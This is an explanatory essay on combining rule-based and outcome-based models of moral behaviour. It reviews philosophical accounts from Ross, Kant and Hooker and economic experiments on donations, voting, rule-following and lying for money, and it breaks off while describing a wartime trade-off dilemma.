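# Combining duty and utility maximisation in one theory of moral behaviour

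## What are rule-based and outcome-based decisions, and how could one theory use both?

People make moral choices in at least two ways. Sometimes they compare the likely results of each option and choose the best. At other times they follow a rule, such as keeping a promise or not lying, with little regard for the results. Philosophers since Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, in the eighteenth century, have argued over which way people should choose. Psychologists and economists study how people actually choose, and the everyday impression is that most people do some of each. They keep promises that bring them no advantage, but break promises when enough is at stake. A single theory of their behaviour has to explain when they follow rules and when they choose by results.

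### The two kinds of decision

In an outcome-based decision, a person chooses the option whose expected results score highest, whatever the act itself is like. Because people rarely know what will happen, they have to find an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Brad Hooker gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of a result worth +5 and a 60% chance of a result worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

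A rule-based decision means choosing an act because it fits, or does not break, a duty or rule, whatever the consequences in the case at hand. The standard example is the ordinary person who keeps a promise, usually just because they made it. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) writes that such a person "thinks in fact much more of the past than of the future".

Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, states the contrast with sets. Write A for all the actions open to someone in situation x, and O for the smaller set of actions that a moral code allows there. The outcome-based chooser searches the whole of A for the action a with the highest value of

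U(x, a) = u(a.x) − u(x),

where u scores states of the world and a.x is the state that action a produces from x. The rule-based chooser stays inside O. Because U depends only on where an action leads, two actions that end in the same state get the same score, even if one of them is a lie. And the top-scoring action may lie outside O, which is where the two choosers part company. O may also contain several actions, in which case the rule alone does not settle what to do.

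Both definitions concern the reason for a choice, so either kind of decision can lead to the same act. A witness may tell the truth in court because she thinks lying is wrong or because she expects the truth to have better results. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which breaking the rule would produce better results than following it.

The trolley problem is the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person would save several. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a siding where it will kill one. In a companion case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and condemn the push, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), although each act kills one person to save five. If only the number of deaths counts,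 both acts are right, and if a flat rule forbids causing death, both are wrong, so neither kind of decision alone easily explains why most people judge the two acts differently.

Each kind of decision has a family of moral theories behind it. Consequentialism, the family behind outcome-based decisions, judges acts by their results alone. Its most famous member, utilitarianism, holds that the right act produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits the classic version of utilitarianism into eleven separate claims, including that pleasure is the only good, that an act is right only if no available alternative has a better result, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as the same benefit to another. A consequentialist can drop some of these claims and keep the rest, for instance by counting knowledge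 or friendship as good in themselves.

Deontological theories hold that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. Kant's version allows no exceptions, so it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Many later deontologists accept a threshold, an amount of good or harm at stake beyond which a rule may be broken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a threshold somewhere between two lives and a thousand would forbid torturing an innocent person to save two others but permit it to save a thousand.

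### Maximising utility without being a utilitarian

The word "utility" causes much confusion because it has several meanings. In plain English it means usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness (Broome, 1991, *Utility*), and he judged actions by that tendency under his "principle of utility". Economists later gave the word a technical sense, in which one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it (Broome, *Lessons from economics*). This definition does not refer to what is good for the person or for anyone else. But economists also went on using "utility" to mean wellbeing, and Broome blames that double use for serious mistakes in both economics and philosophy.

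*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, explains the technical sense of utility with a simple example. Jill lists her options on lined paper, with the ones she prefers higher up and ties on the same line. She can do this as long as she can compare any two options and her preferences do not run in a circle. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function for Jill. The numbers 3, 2, 1 work as well as 900, 7, 1, since only the order matters. If she picks the highest option she can get, she has maximised utility. The theory does not prescribe particular aims. A man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots is not irrational for that alone, but he is if he also prefers being healthy to being ill.

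A utility function scores options numerically so that the agent chooses the one with the highest score. A miser can have one, and so can someone who always ranks keeping a promise first. A utilitarian is the special case of an agent whose ranking follows everyone's total welfare. An experiment can therefore show that people are not utilitarians without showing whether they maximise some other utility function. Because the definition is so general, "she maximised her utility" predicts nothing until someone specifies what raises or lowers an option's score. Without that, as the same chapter points out, the explanation of every choice would be that the agent preferred it.

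### Decision procedures and standards of rightness

A separate distinction is between a decision procedure, which is how an agent reaches a choice, and a standard of rightness, which is what makes the choice right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, total return makes a stock purchase a good one, but buying an index fund may be a better method than trying to forecast returns. The classic utilitarians Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all denied that people should work out the general happiness before every act.

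Hooker collects reasons why even someone who cares only about results should not decide by calculating them. People often do not know all their options, what each might lead to, how good or bad those results would be, or how likely they are. Finding out can take more time than the information is worth. A commuter who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and meanwhile loses forty-five minutes a day walking to work, loses more than the better bicycle could make up for. People also underrate the harm to others of acts that benefit themselves. And if everyone knew that others would steal or break promises whenever they calculated that doing so would have better results, nobody could trust anybody. Hooker concludes that the decision procedure with the best results consists mostly of familiar rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, together with an overriding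 rule to prevent disasters. He reports that virtually all consequentialists agree.

The procedure and the standard can then conflict. Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether he left work early the day before. He did, and since no disaster is at stake, he follows the rule against lying and admits it. The truth annoys the boss and damages their relationship, and nobody would have discovered a lie. If the rightness of each act depends on its own results, the honest answer was wrong, even though the employee followed the procedure that this standard recommends.

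So a convinced utilitarian may routinely follow rules. Someone who watches her keep a promise learns something about how she makes decisions, but very little about what she believes makes an act right. Theories of moral behaviour mostly describe how people make decisions, but readers can easily mistake them for claims about what is right.

### A promise worth 10 units

Suppose Ruth has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. Keeping the promise gives the friend 10 units of benefit. If she breaks it, she can spend the day at a food bank, which gives strangers 12 units in total. In a second version, the river has flooded and Ruth owns a boat, so breaking the promise gives strangers 1,000 units.

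Someone who considers only outcomes breaks the promise both times, because 12 and 1,000 are both more than 10. A strict rule-follower keeps it both times. Many people would keep it at 12 and break it at 1,000.

The example comes from Ross, who compared keeping a promise that would give one person 1,000 units of good with breaking it to give someone else 1,001. He thought that "only a much greater disparity of value" would justify breaking the promise. For instance, he thought a person should miss a trivial appointment if doing so would prevent a serious accident. He based these judgments on his own reflection and his confidence that most people would reach the same view, not on measurements of what people do.

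Utilitarians can reply, as Ross discussed, that breaking a promise damages trust and the sum should include that damage. If the lost trust counts as 3 units, the strangers' benefit falls from 12 to 9, and even the calculator keeps the promise. Ross answered that one can always increase the benefit of breaking the promise until it outweighs the loss. If the strangers' benefit is 14, the net figure is 11, so the calculator breaks the promise for a gain of one unit, and the doubt about such a small gain returns. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anyone's general confidence in promises, but Ross thought the duty would remain. The units in Ruth's case therefore already cover every effect, including trust and disappointment. They are also units of benefit that can be added up across people, a much stronger assumption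 than Jill's list of preferences requires. Ross himself thought good had a definite amount but doubted that anyone could measure it exactly.

People who keep the promise at 12 are evidence against utilitarianism as a theory of behaviour, but they don't refute it as a theory of duty, because a theory of duty doesn't predict what people will do. A classical utilitarian can say that they are mistaken, and that people should revise common-sense morality where it conflicts with the greater good, a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) takes seriously. Defenders of the theory of duty still have to answer arguments, such as that it overlooks the special claim of the person promised or that it contradicts convictions that stand up to reflection. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics", but he meant convictions that people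 have compared and examined, and he would reject one that clashed with a better-supported one.

A theory of behaviour cannot be defended that way. If the theory is that people choose whatever produces the most benefit, and people keep the promise at 12, the theory is wrong about them, even if it is sound moral advice. The same mathematics can be used for either kind of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents expected utility theory as an account of how people should choose under uncertainty, and classical economists have often used it to describe how people do choose.

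### Ways to combine the two

Researchers have proposed several ways in which one agent could keep the promise at 12 and break it at 1,000.

- Duties can be terms in a single score, so that Ruth adds some value for having kept her word to her friend's 10 units and breaks the promise only when the strangers' benefit exceeds the sum.
- Rules can set limits on maximisation: a constraint, meaning a rule that removes options from the menu before the agent compares the rest by results, takes promise-breaking off Ruth's list until the stakes pass a threshold.
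- Under universalisation, Ruth judges the act by what would happen if everyone in her position did it, and finds that promises would be worth little if everyone dropped them for a gain of 2 units, while everyone could drop them for a flood rescue without much harm.
- Two mental processes may compete, as in the brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and colleagues that Friedrich cites, with a fast automatic response backing the rule and slower conscious reasoning backing the better result.
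- Rules can be shortcuts, which Ruth follows because working out the results each time is costly and unreliable, and which she drops when a disaster is plainly in view.

Contractualism, the view that right acts are those permitted by terms the affected people would agree to, is another account of where the rules come from. On this view, Ruth keeps her promise at 12 because nobody in her friend's place would accept a rule that let people break promises for so little.

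Ruth's promise gives a reason to Ruth in particular, whereas the strangers' need gives a reason to anyone who can help. This difference is a problem for philosophers who want a mixed theory of duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one cannot simply weigh the two sorts of reason against each other without losing what makes the personal ones distinctive. Psychologists need not worry much about this, because accurate predictions of what people do would count in favour of a single score with a term for promises, whether or not the weighing makes philosophical sense.

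Ruth's two choices fit every proposal on the list, so the psychologist can't tell from them which one is right. Suppose she adds a value d for keeping her word. She keeps the promise when the strangers' benefit is 12, so 10 + d is more than 12, and she breaks it when their benefit is 1,000, so 10 + d is less than 1,000. That puts d between 2 and 990. A fixed threshold anywhere between 12 and 1,000 would explain the same choices. To tell the two accounts apart, the psychologist has to vary something else, such as the friend's benefit. If d is 100, Ruth switches when the strangers' benefit passes 110, just like someone with a fixed threshold at 110. But if the friend's benefit rises from 10 to 60, Ruth's switching point moves up to 160, while the other person's stays at 110.

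## What do people do that outcomes alone cannot explain?

In a large election, one vote almost never decides the result. Suppose a citizen would gain $1,000 if her candidate won, and voting takes half an hour that she values at $10. If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, her expected gain from voting is a tenth of a cent. Yet millions of people in her position vote. Economists call this the paradox of voting. Alger and Laslier write that purely consequentialist motives cannot explain turnout in large elections.

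But a voter who cares about other people has more to gain. Suppose she thinks her candidate would bring $100 to each of ten million people. A one-in-a-million chance of producing that billion dollars is worth $1,000. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only 5 cents, that leaves $50, which is easily worth half an hour of her time. *Altruism and Voting* derives a large turnout from altruism, without appealing to civic duty. It also cites evidence that people who vote tend to be more generous in the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say.

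Voter turnout alone doesn't refute the theory that people choose by results, because a defender can always suggest another result that the voter might care about. To refute it, researchers need a prediction that the theory makes regardless of which results a person values.

### Changing the chance that a choice takes effect

*Social preferences or sacred values* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) describes a donor who has some money and writes down how much of it to give to charity. With probability p, which she knows before she chooses, the organisers carry out her decision. Otherwise they ignore it, and the charity gets an amount they fixed in advance. Chen and Schonger prove that a donor who cares only about results will choose the same donation at every p above zero. This prediction holds whether she is selfish, generous, envious or keen on equality.

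Suppose a donor gives 4 of her 20 francs when her decision is certain to take effect. She gives no more because she values keeping the next franc slightly more than the good it would do. If p, the probability that her decision takes effect, falls to 3/16, an extra franc is less likely to reach the charity, but she is also less likely to lose it. The expected cost and benefit shrink in the same proportion, so 4 francs is still her best donation.

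The proof assumes that people's choices under risk respect first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every possible result, it gives at least as high a chance of something the donor considers at least as good. People are assumed never to prefer a dominated lottery, and to strictly prefer the dominating one if that chance is higher for at least one result. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a 3-in-16 chance of tea to a 3-in-16 chance of coffee, if she gets water otherwise.

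Let x and y be the results of two donations when they take effect, and z the fixed result when they don't. Suppose that at some p above zero the donor likes "x with probability p, otherwise z" at least as much as "y with probability p, otherwise z". The theorem is that she then has the same preference at every other p above zero. Chen and Schonger (2022) prove this in two steps in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values*. The donor must like x at least as much as y, because if she preferred y, the lottery containing y would strictly dominate and she would have preferred that lottery. The lottery containing x therefore dominates at any other p too.

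Economists usually make the stronger assumption that people maximise expected utility. But people often violate expected utility theory, so if donations did change with p, it would be unclear whether that theory was wrong or people cared about more than results. The weaker assumption also holds in cumulative prospect theory, a leading alternative that allows for some of those violations. The theorem even covers a donor who cares what the recipient thinks of her, because the recipient can infer her choice only if it takes effect.

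A strict rule-follower doesn't respond to p either. Chen and Schonger model this person as ranking options by duty and using results only to break ties. If her duty is to give at least a tenth of her 20 francs, she picks whichever donation of 2 francs or more has the best results. Neither step depends on p. So if people give different amounts at different probabilities, at least some of them must be trading duty off against results. A constant donation is harder to interpret, because it could come from either pure type or from a mixed donor for whom the same amount happens to be best by both duty and results.

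### How a duty gets cheaper

Suppose a donor with 20 francs chooses the donation d that maximises

p·ln(20 − d) + 0.25·ln(d).

The first term is the value of the money she keeps, which depends on her choice only if the decision takes effect. Because it is a logarithm, each extra franc is worth less to her than the one before. The second term is a duty to give. It depends only on the figure she writes down, so it has no p in front of it. (What she keeps when her decision is ignored is fixed, so it drops out.) At the best donation, one more franc adds as much to the duty term as it takes from the money term:

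p/(20 − d) = 0.25/d, which gives d = 5/(p + 0.25).

She gives 4 francs when her decision is certain to take effect, and about 11.4 when it takes effect with probability p = 3/16. Her sense of duty is just as strong, but acting on it costs her less because she probably won't have to hand over the money.

Now suppose she feels the duty only if the charity receives her donation. Then p multiplies both terms and cancels out, so she gives 4 francs at any probability.

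| Chance that the decision takes effect | Best donation if she feels the duty regardless | Best donation if she feels it only when the money arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15/16 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1/2 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 3/16 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| 1/100 | 19.2 | 4.0 |

In this example, a bigger donation is always better as a matter of duty. Someone else might think she owes exactly 2 francs but give 10 because she likes what the charity does. As p fell, her donation would fall from 10 towards 2. So the direction of the change indicates whether a person thinks she owes more or less than she would give for the results alone.

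### Sealed envelopes and a shredder

Chen and Schonger ran the test in Zurich with people aged 18 to 30, who could give any part of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) to Doctors Without Borders. Participants wrote down an amount and sealed it in an envelope. The organisers then spun a wheel with 16 numbers, opened the envelopes whose decisions took effect, and shredded the rest. They had demonstrated the shredder beforehand and opened its bin so that everyone could check that it destroyed the paper. Not even the researchers would learn what was in a shredded envelope, so a decision that didn't take effect couldn't change anyone's opinion of the donor or contribute to the study's data.

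Participants whose decision had a 15/16 chance of taking effect gave 25% of their money on average, while those whose decision had a 3/16 chance gave 38%.

The shredder also destroyed most of the evidence, leaving only 71 envelopes to analyse from 264 participants. With so few envelopes, the difference was significant only at the 10% level in the main regression, although a test comparing medians gave a p-value of 0.04. On its own, this experiment is only suggestive.

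The online experiment was much larger. Chen and Schonger recruited 902 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and let each of them split a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The probability that the decision took effect was 100%, 66%, 33%, 5% or 1%. Average donations rose at each step as the probability fell, from 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to take effect to 27% when the chance was 1%. The effect was significant at the 5% level. This time the researchers could see every decision, including those that didn't take effect, so the experiment lacked the main advantage of the shredder.

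The changes are small in money terms, since going from 18% to 27% of 50 cents means giving about 4.5 cents more. Most of the evidence comes from the lowest probabilities, 5% and 1%. Other differences between donors matter far more than the probability, which explains less than 1% of the variation in how much people gave. Still, the theorem predicts no change, and both experiments found a change in the same direction.

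Chen and Schonger also fitted to the online data a simple model in which each person wants to keep money but feels a duty to give some target amount. The estimated target is 25% of the bonus, close to what people gave when the chance was 1%. But the model assumes everyone has the same target, which can't be literally true.

Bone marrow registries seem to show a similar pattern. Bergstrom and colleagues found in 2009 that people are less likely to sign up if they belong to an ethnic group whose members are more likely to be called to donate. Perhaps signing up feels like a duty, and people are more willing to do it when surgery is unlikely. This evidence is weaker than the experiments, because registered donors can change their minds and nobody assigned the chances of being called at random.

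### Fair shares and mental effort

Some people might care about the charity's expected share rather than about duty. Suppose a donor wants the expected donation to Doctors Without Borders to be 3 francs. If the charity gets nothing when her decision is ignored, she has to choose a donation of 3.2 francs at p = 15/16 and 16 francs at p = 3/16. So she gives more as p falls, like the donor with a duty.

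This donor violates the theorem's assumption because she cares about the lottery itself as well as its outcome. Many people feel something similar. Someone with one concert ticket and two equally deserving friends may be happy for either to have it, but still prefer tossing a fair coin to tossing a biased one.

To check for this, Chen and Schonger varied the fixed donation. If a participant's decision was ignored, the charity got nothing in one group and the whole sum in the other. In the second group, a donor who wants the charity to expect 3 francs should choose to donate about 1.9 francs at p = 15/16 and nothing at p = 3/16, where the charity can already expect more than 16 francs without her. So her donation should fall as p falls. Instead, donations rose as p fell in both groups, from 28% to 40% when the fixed donation was nothing and from 20% to 34% when it was the whole sum.

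So a concern for expected shares can't be the main reason for the change, though it could be a minor one.

In the laboratory, the median donation was significantly lower when the charity would otherwise get everything. Neither a pure concern for results nor the simple duty in the formula above, d = 5/(p + 0.25), predicts this, since the formula doesn't include the fixed donation.

Mental effort is another possible explanation. Working out exactly how much to give takes thought, and people may fall back on a quick, generous habit when the decision probably won't count. If so, they should spend less time deciding when p is low. In the laboratory, they spent roughly the same time at both probabilities. Online, Chen and Schonger could time only the whole session, but sessions were shorter when the decision was certain to take effect, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

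### Voting and shared guilt

A vote may also have no effect, and here p is the chance that it decides the result. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) argues that large elections favour whichever option voters think is morally better. Suppose a voter would gain $10 if option A won, but thinks B is the ethical choice and gets satisfaction worth 50 cents from voting for B, whichever option wins. Voting for A is better for her only if p × $10 is more than 50 cents, so p must be above 5%. She might vote for A in a committee of five but for B in a city election, where p is much smaller.

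Turnout adds to this effect. If voting is 30 cents' worth of trouble, people in a large election who would get only 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from an ethical vote stay at home, so those who vote tend to have strong moral feelings. Feddersen and colleagues varied the chance of casting the deciding vote in experiments and report results consistent with the theory.

Real elections are a less clean test of whether people care about more than outcomes than the experiment with shredded envelopes. The vote count is public, so a vote that doesn't decide the winner still changes the margin and might give the winner more legitimacy. Chen and Schonger, citing an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, point out that people may also vote so that they can tell others they did.

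In a laboratory experiment reported in *Moral transgressions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2021), groups of three voted on whether to commit a moral transgression. Participants voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass. This pattern remained among decisive votes, so reliance on others to settle the matter does not fully explain it. A decisive vote for the transgression has the same result whether the voter acts alone or with two others, so someone who cares only about results should be equally willing in both cases.

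A fixed duty doesn't explain this either. Guilt seems instead to be divided among the people responsible. If a transgression carries 6 units of guilt and gains each voter 4 units, a person would refuse to approve it alone but would agree if three people shared the guilt, at 2 units each. Some participants might also want the group to agree, so the researchers ran further treatments to separate that motive from shared responsibility. *Utilitarian or deontological models of moral behavior* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Timofeyev, 2022) examines the wider question of which family of models better predicts morally questionable decisions.

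### Obeying a pointless rule

Donations and votes both have results that a person might reasonably care about, but another set of experiments removes such results almost entirely. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used a task in which people could follow a rule at their own expense. They found that people's behaviour in the task was related to how they played four economic games, including the dictator game.

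Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran a simplified version online. Each participant moved a circle across the screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. Participants read that the rule was to wait at the light until it turned green, but also that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Both a selfish person and a utilitarian should run the light, since waiting costs the participant money and helps nobody else.

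Seventy percent of the 4,970 people who did the basic version waited. Another 2,762 people answered questions to check that they understood how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58% of them waited. So some people in the basic version probably waited by mistake, but most people still waited when they understood the cost. The rate was 60% both in an abstract version without a traffic light and in a university laboratory, similar to the 62.5% that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had found in theirs. On average, participants gave up 48% of what they could have earned, compared with about 28% in dictator games.

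Gächter and colleagues then asked people what they would do if different proportions of other participants broke the rule. About 20% said they would follow it however many others broke it, and 34% said they would always break it. Another 31% said they would follow it only if enough others did, and 15% gave answers with no consistent pattern. In a separate experiment, participants watched recordings of previous players. When all six players on screen ran the light, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else.

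The researchers also measured how many more people followed the rule when breaking it had consequences. They set aside $1 for the Red Cross for each participant and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule, which raised compliance from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance that participants would lose all their earnings if they broke the rule made almost no further difference, but a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%. So most of the people who waited when a donation or their earnings were at stake would probably have waited anyway.

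Waiting at a light on a screen is hardly a moral duty, however, and participants may have taken "the rule" as an instruction from the people paying them. They may also have waited because they thought others would disapprove if they didn't. About 90% of the people asked to judge the behaviour said most others would find breaking the rule at least somewhat inappropriate. The best evidence that people respect the rule itself is that 20% would wait whatever others did.

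Following rules can also benefit people who are grouped with other rule-followers. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov secretly sorted participants by how willing they were to follow a pointless rule, then had them play games in which everyone gains if everyone contributes. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers fell over time. When the researchers didn't sort people, rule-followers and rule-breakers behaved alike. But participants who waited alone at the light could expect no such benefit from following the rule.

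### Warm glow and self-image

People may also give because giving feels good, which economists call "warm glow". Whether this counts against an outcome-based theory depends on what produces the feeling. If a donor feels good only when the charity gets her money, a shredded envelope gives her no glow and her donation shouldn't depend on p, as in the right-hand column of the table. If she feels good as soon as she decides to be generous, her donation rises as p falls, just as it would if she had a duty. Chen and Schonger's results are evidence against the first kind of glow as a full explanation, but not against the second.

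Reputation is a similar problem, although the sealed envelopes deal with most of it. There is also some evidence that an audience has the opposite effect. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim ran a dictator game in which the recipients were in the room and couldn't tell whether a low payment was the dictator's choice or the result of chance. According to Chen and Schonger, the dictators became more generous as p rose. Presumably a selfish dictator could blame chance only when p was low.

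But a donor can't hide her decision from herself. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2011 that people invest in their moral identity by acting well now, which helps them see themselves as good people and behave well later. Writing a generous figure on the form could improve a donor's self-image even if the organisers shred it, and at p = 3/16 this is cheap. The term 0.25·ln(d) could represent self-image as easily as duty. Bénabou and Henkel, reviewing research on self-image, list among its effects a preference for telling the truth and "hypothetical bias", the tendency to choose differently when a choice isn't real.

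Concern for their image can also make people look more principled than they are. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of measuring how much people value a life-saving donation. One is a single choice between the donation and a sum of money. The other is a list of such choices with different sums, one of which is randomly chosen to count. Someone who refuses every sum on the list seems to put an infinite price on a life. But each refusal will probably not count, so people can look good while giving up little money on average.

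Duty could also make people more generous on the list, because each choice on it has a smaller chance of taking effect. But Bénabou and colleagues predicted that concern for image would inflate generosity more in the single choice when image matters little, and more on the list when it matters a lot. Their experiment found this reversal, which a fixed duty doesn't explain. This is good evidence that image affects choices that look like matters of principle, though it doesn't show that image accounts for all of them.

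Chen and Schonger reply that self-image and duty are different motives. In economic models of self-image, people behave differently if they expect to find out how their peers behaved, whereas a Kantian duty doesn't depend on that. Chen and Schonger's experiments can't separate the two motives because they didn't vary what donors would learn about each other.

Counting self-image as a result would let us describe the donor as maximising results, but we could explain any duty that way, and the theory would then predict as little as an unspecified utility function does. To test the self-image theory against duty, researchers could tell some donors that they will see what everyone else gave, while still shredding the envelopes. This should change what donors give if they care about their self-image, but not if they are acting from duty.

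## What do people do that fixed rules cannot explain?

A strict rule against lying forbids a lie whether it would earn a dollar or a thousand. If each person either always followed or always ignored such a rule, the share of people who lied would not depend on what the liar gained or what someone else lost. Economists have tested this mostly by giving people a chance to lie for money.

### Lies worth one dollar and ten

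*Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) reports experiments in which a sender knew what two options would pay each player, and a receiver had to pick one without knowing the payments. Before the receiver chose, the sender sent a message claiming either that option A would earn the receiver more or that option B would. Option A always paid the receiver more, so recommending B was a lie, and the sender earned more if the receiver believed it.

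Under option A, the sender got $5 and the receiver got $6 or $15. Under option B, the sender got $6 or $15 and the receiver got $5.

| What a successful lie did | Senders who lied | People who chose the same payments when no lie was needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender gained $1, receiver lost $1 | 36% | 66% |
| Sender gained $1, receiver lost $10 | 17% | 42% |
| Sender gained $10, receiver lost $10 | 52% | 90% |

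The share of senders who lied fell by about half when the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10, then tripled when the sender's gain also rose to $10. If people followed a fixed rule about lying, the same share would lie in all three cases.

The last column comes from a version in which people chose between the two pairs of payments and sent no message. Receivers had followed the message about 80% of the time, and senders had expected this, so Gneezy carried out these choices with a probability of 80%. Someone who cares only about who gets how much money should be as willing to lie for option B as to choose it outright. Whatever the stakes, far fewer people lied for option B than chose it outright.

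Guilt could account for much of this. In *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) assume that a sender feels bad in proportion to how far the receiver's payment falls short of what she expected. Suppose she expects $10. A lie that cuts her payment from $6 to $5 adds $1 to the shortfall, while one that cuts it from $15 to $5 adds $5. If the sender minds each dollar of shortfall as much as losing 50 cents, he will tell the first lie if he gains more than 50 cents, and the second if he gains more than $2.50. He will therefore tell the first lie for $1 and the second for $10, but he won't tell the second for $1. The percentages in the table follow the same order.

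If other people's disappointment counts as a result, this sender is choosing by results. The theory also fits the behaviour of the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who writes that he never lies outside poker. In a game, he told an opponent after a hand that he had held a jack and a ten, when he had held a ten and a six. Poker players expect such lies, so presumably nobody was disappointed. Battigalli and colleagues don't claim that guilt explains everything, and they add a dislike of lying itself to explain the gap between the two columns.

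### Two types of people, or many prices?

The percentages could also come from two types of people, each following a fixed rule. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) showed that Gneezy's data fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If the population is split evenly, the share who lie should be half the share who chose option B when no lie was needed. That gives 33%, 21% and 45%, not far from the actual 36%, 17% and 52%. Hurkens and Kartik couldn't reject this hypothesis with data from their own experiments either.

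To test whether people follow fixed rules, researchers have to observe the same people as the amount of money they lose by being honest changes. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, asked 261 students in Zurich to imagine being a chief executive who has to announce the firm's earnings. The true figure was 31 cents per share, but the market expected 35, and the students read that announcing 35 was legal. Each student made the choice five times. Announcing 35 always earned them 1.50 Swiss francs, while the honest announcement earned a different amount each time, from 0.30 to 1.50 francs.

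When honesty cost nothing, 82% of the students told the truth. The share fell to 52% at a cost of 0.30 francs, then to 31%, 23% and, at 1.20 francs, 21%. The two-type theory can accommodate the first drop, because people who don't mind lying have no reason to prefer either announcement when both pay the same. But it predicts no change after that. The fall from 52% to 21% means that at least 31% of the students told the truth at 0.30 francs and lied at 1.20.

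In Gibson and colleagues' model, each person dislikes lying to some degree and tells the truth when that dislike outweighs the money they would gain by lying. Someone who minds lying as much as losing 50 centimes tells the truth when it costs them 30 centimes and lies when it costs them 60. The researchers also used a questionnaire to measure how far each student regarded honesty as a value that should not be traded for other things. Students with high scores told the truth more often and were less affected by how much money it cost them. Even at the top of the scale, though, students were estimated to tell the truth less often as the cost rose.

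The sums were tiny, and the lie hurt nobody because a computer played the market. Students who see five versions of a question that differ only in price may also think they are being asked to name their own price.

### Larger rewards

If each person lied whenever the reward exceeded a fixed amount, lying should become much more common as the reward grows, but in the most widely used test it doesn't. Participants roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result, and receive more money for some reports than for others. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 such experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average if everyone is honest and 1 is the average if everyone claims the best-paid result, the average report was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained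 by lying. The average hardly changed as the maximum gain rose from a few cents to $50.

Most earlier studies of stakes used students, but *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports the same result for a broader online sample in the United Kingdom.

Average cheating can stay the same as the stakes rise even when individuals change their behaviour. Hilbig and Thielmann had participants report die rolls many times for different sums, some of them above €100. Some participants never cheated, and others cheated for almost any sum. A third group cheated more as the sum grew, and a fourth cheated less. In a different game, described in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, 100 people lied more with £5 at stake on each trial than with a penny.

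*Incentives and cheating* (2017) points out that studies using sender-receiver games and studies using private reports have found different effects of incentives. One possible reason is that lying feels worse as the reward grows, which Gibson and colleagues allow for in their model. If lying for $50 feels fifty times as bad as lying for $1, a person will make the same choice both times.

A fixed rule also predicts a flat response to money, so these experiments are weaker evidence against fixed rules than Gneezy's. But the reports themselves don't fit a rule against lying. Participants report a five on a six-sided die more often than one time in six, so some must be lying without claiming the maximum. When people report many coin tosses, fewer than 1 in 20 claim the winning side every time, and most are either honest or exaggerate a little. Someone who wins 10 of 20 tosses and reports 12 has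 broken the rule, but she could have claimed eight more wins.

### How many civilians may an army kill?

Most dilemmas in moral psychology offer only two options, so people who want to partly fulfil two duties cannot. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dilemma that allows compromises.

Two countries are at war, and country A is certain to win. If it fights only the enemy army, 6 million soldiers will die, about half on each side. It can also bomb civilians to make the enemy surrender sooner. Killing 4 million civilians would end the war immediately and save almost all the soldiers. Killing fewer would save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Under a strict rule against killing civilians, country A would kill none, while minimising total deaths would mean killing 4 million.

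In the study, 1,745 American adults recruited online judged what felt morally right in 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk varied from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Participants went through the scenarios twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

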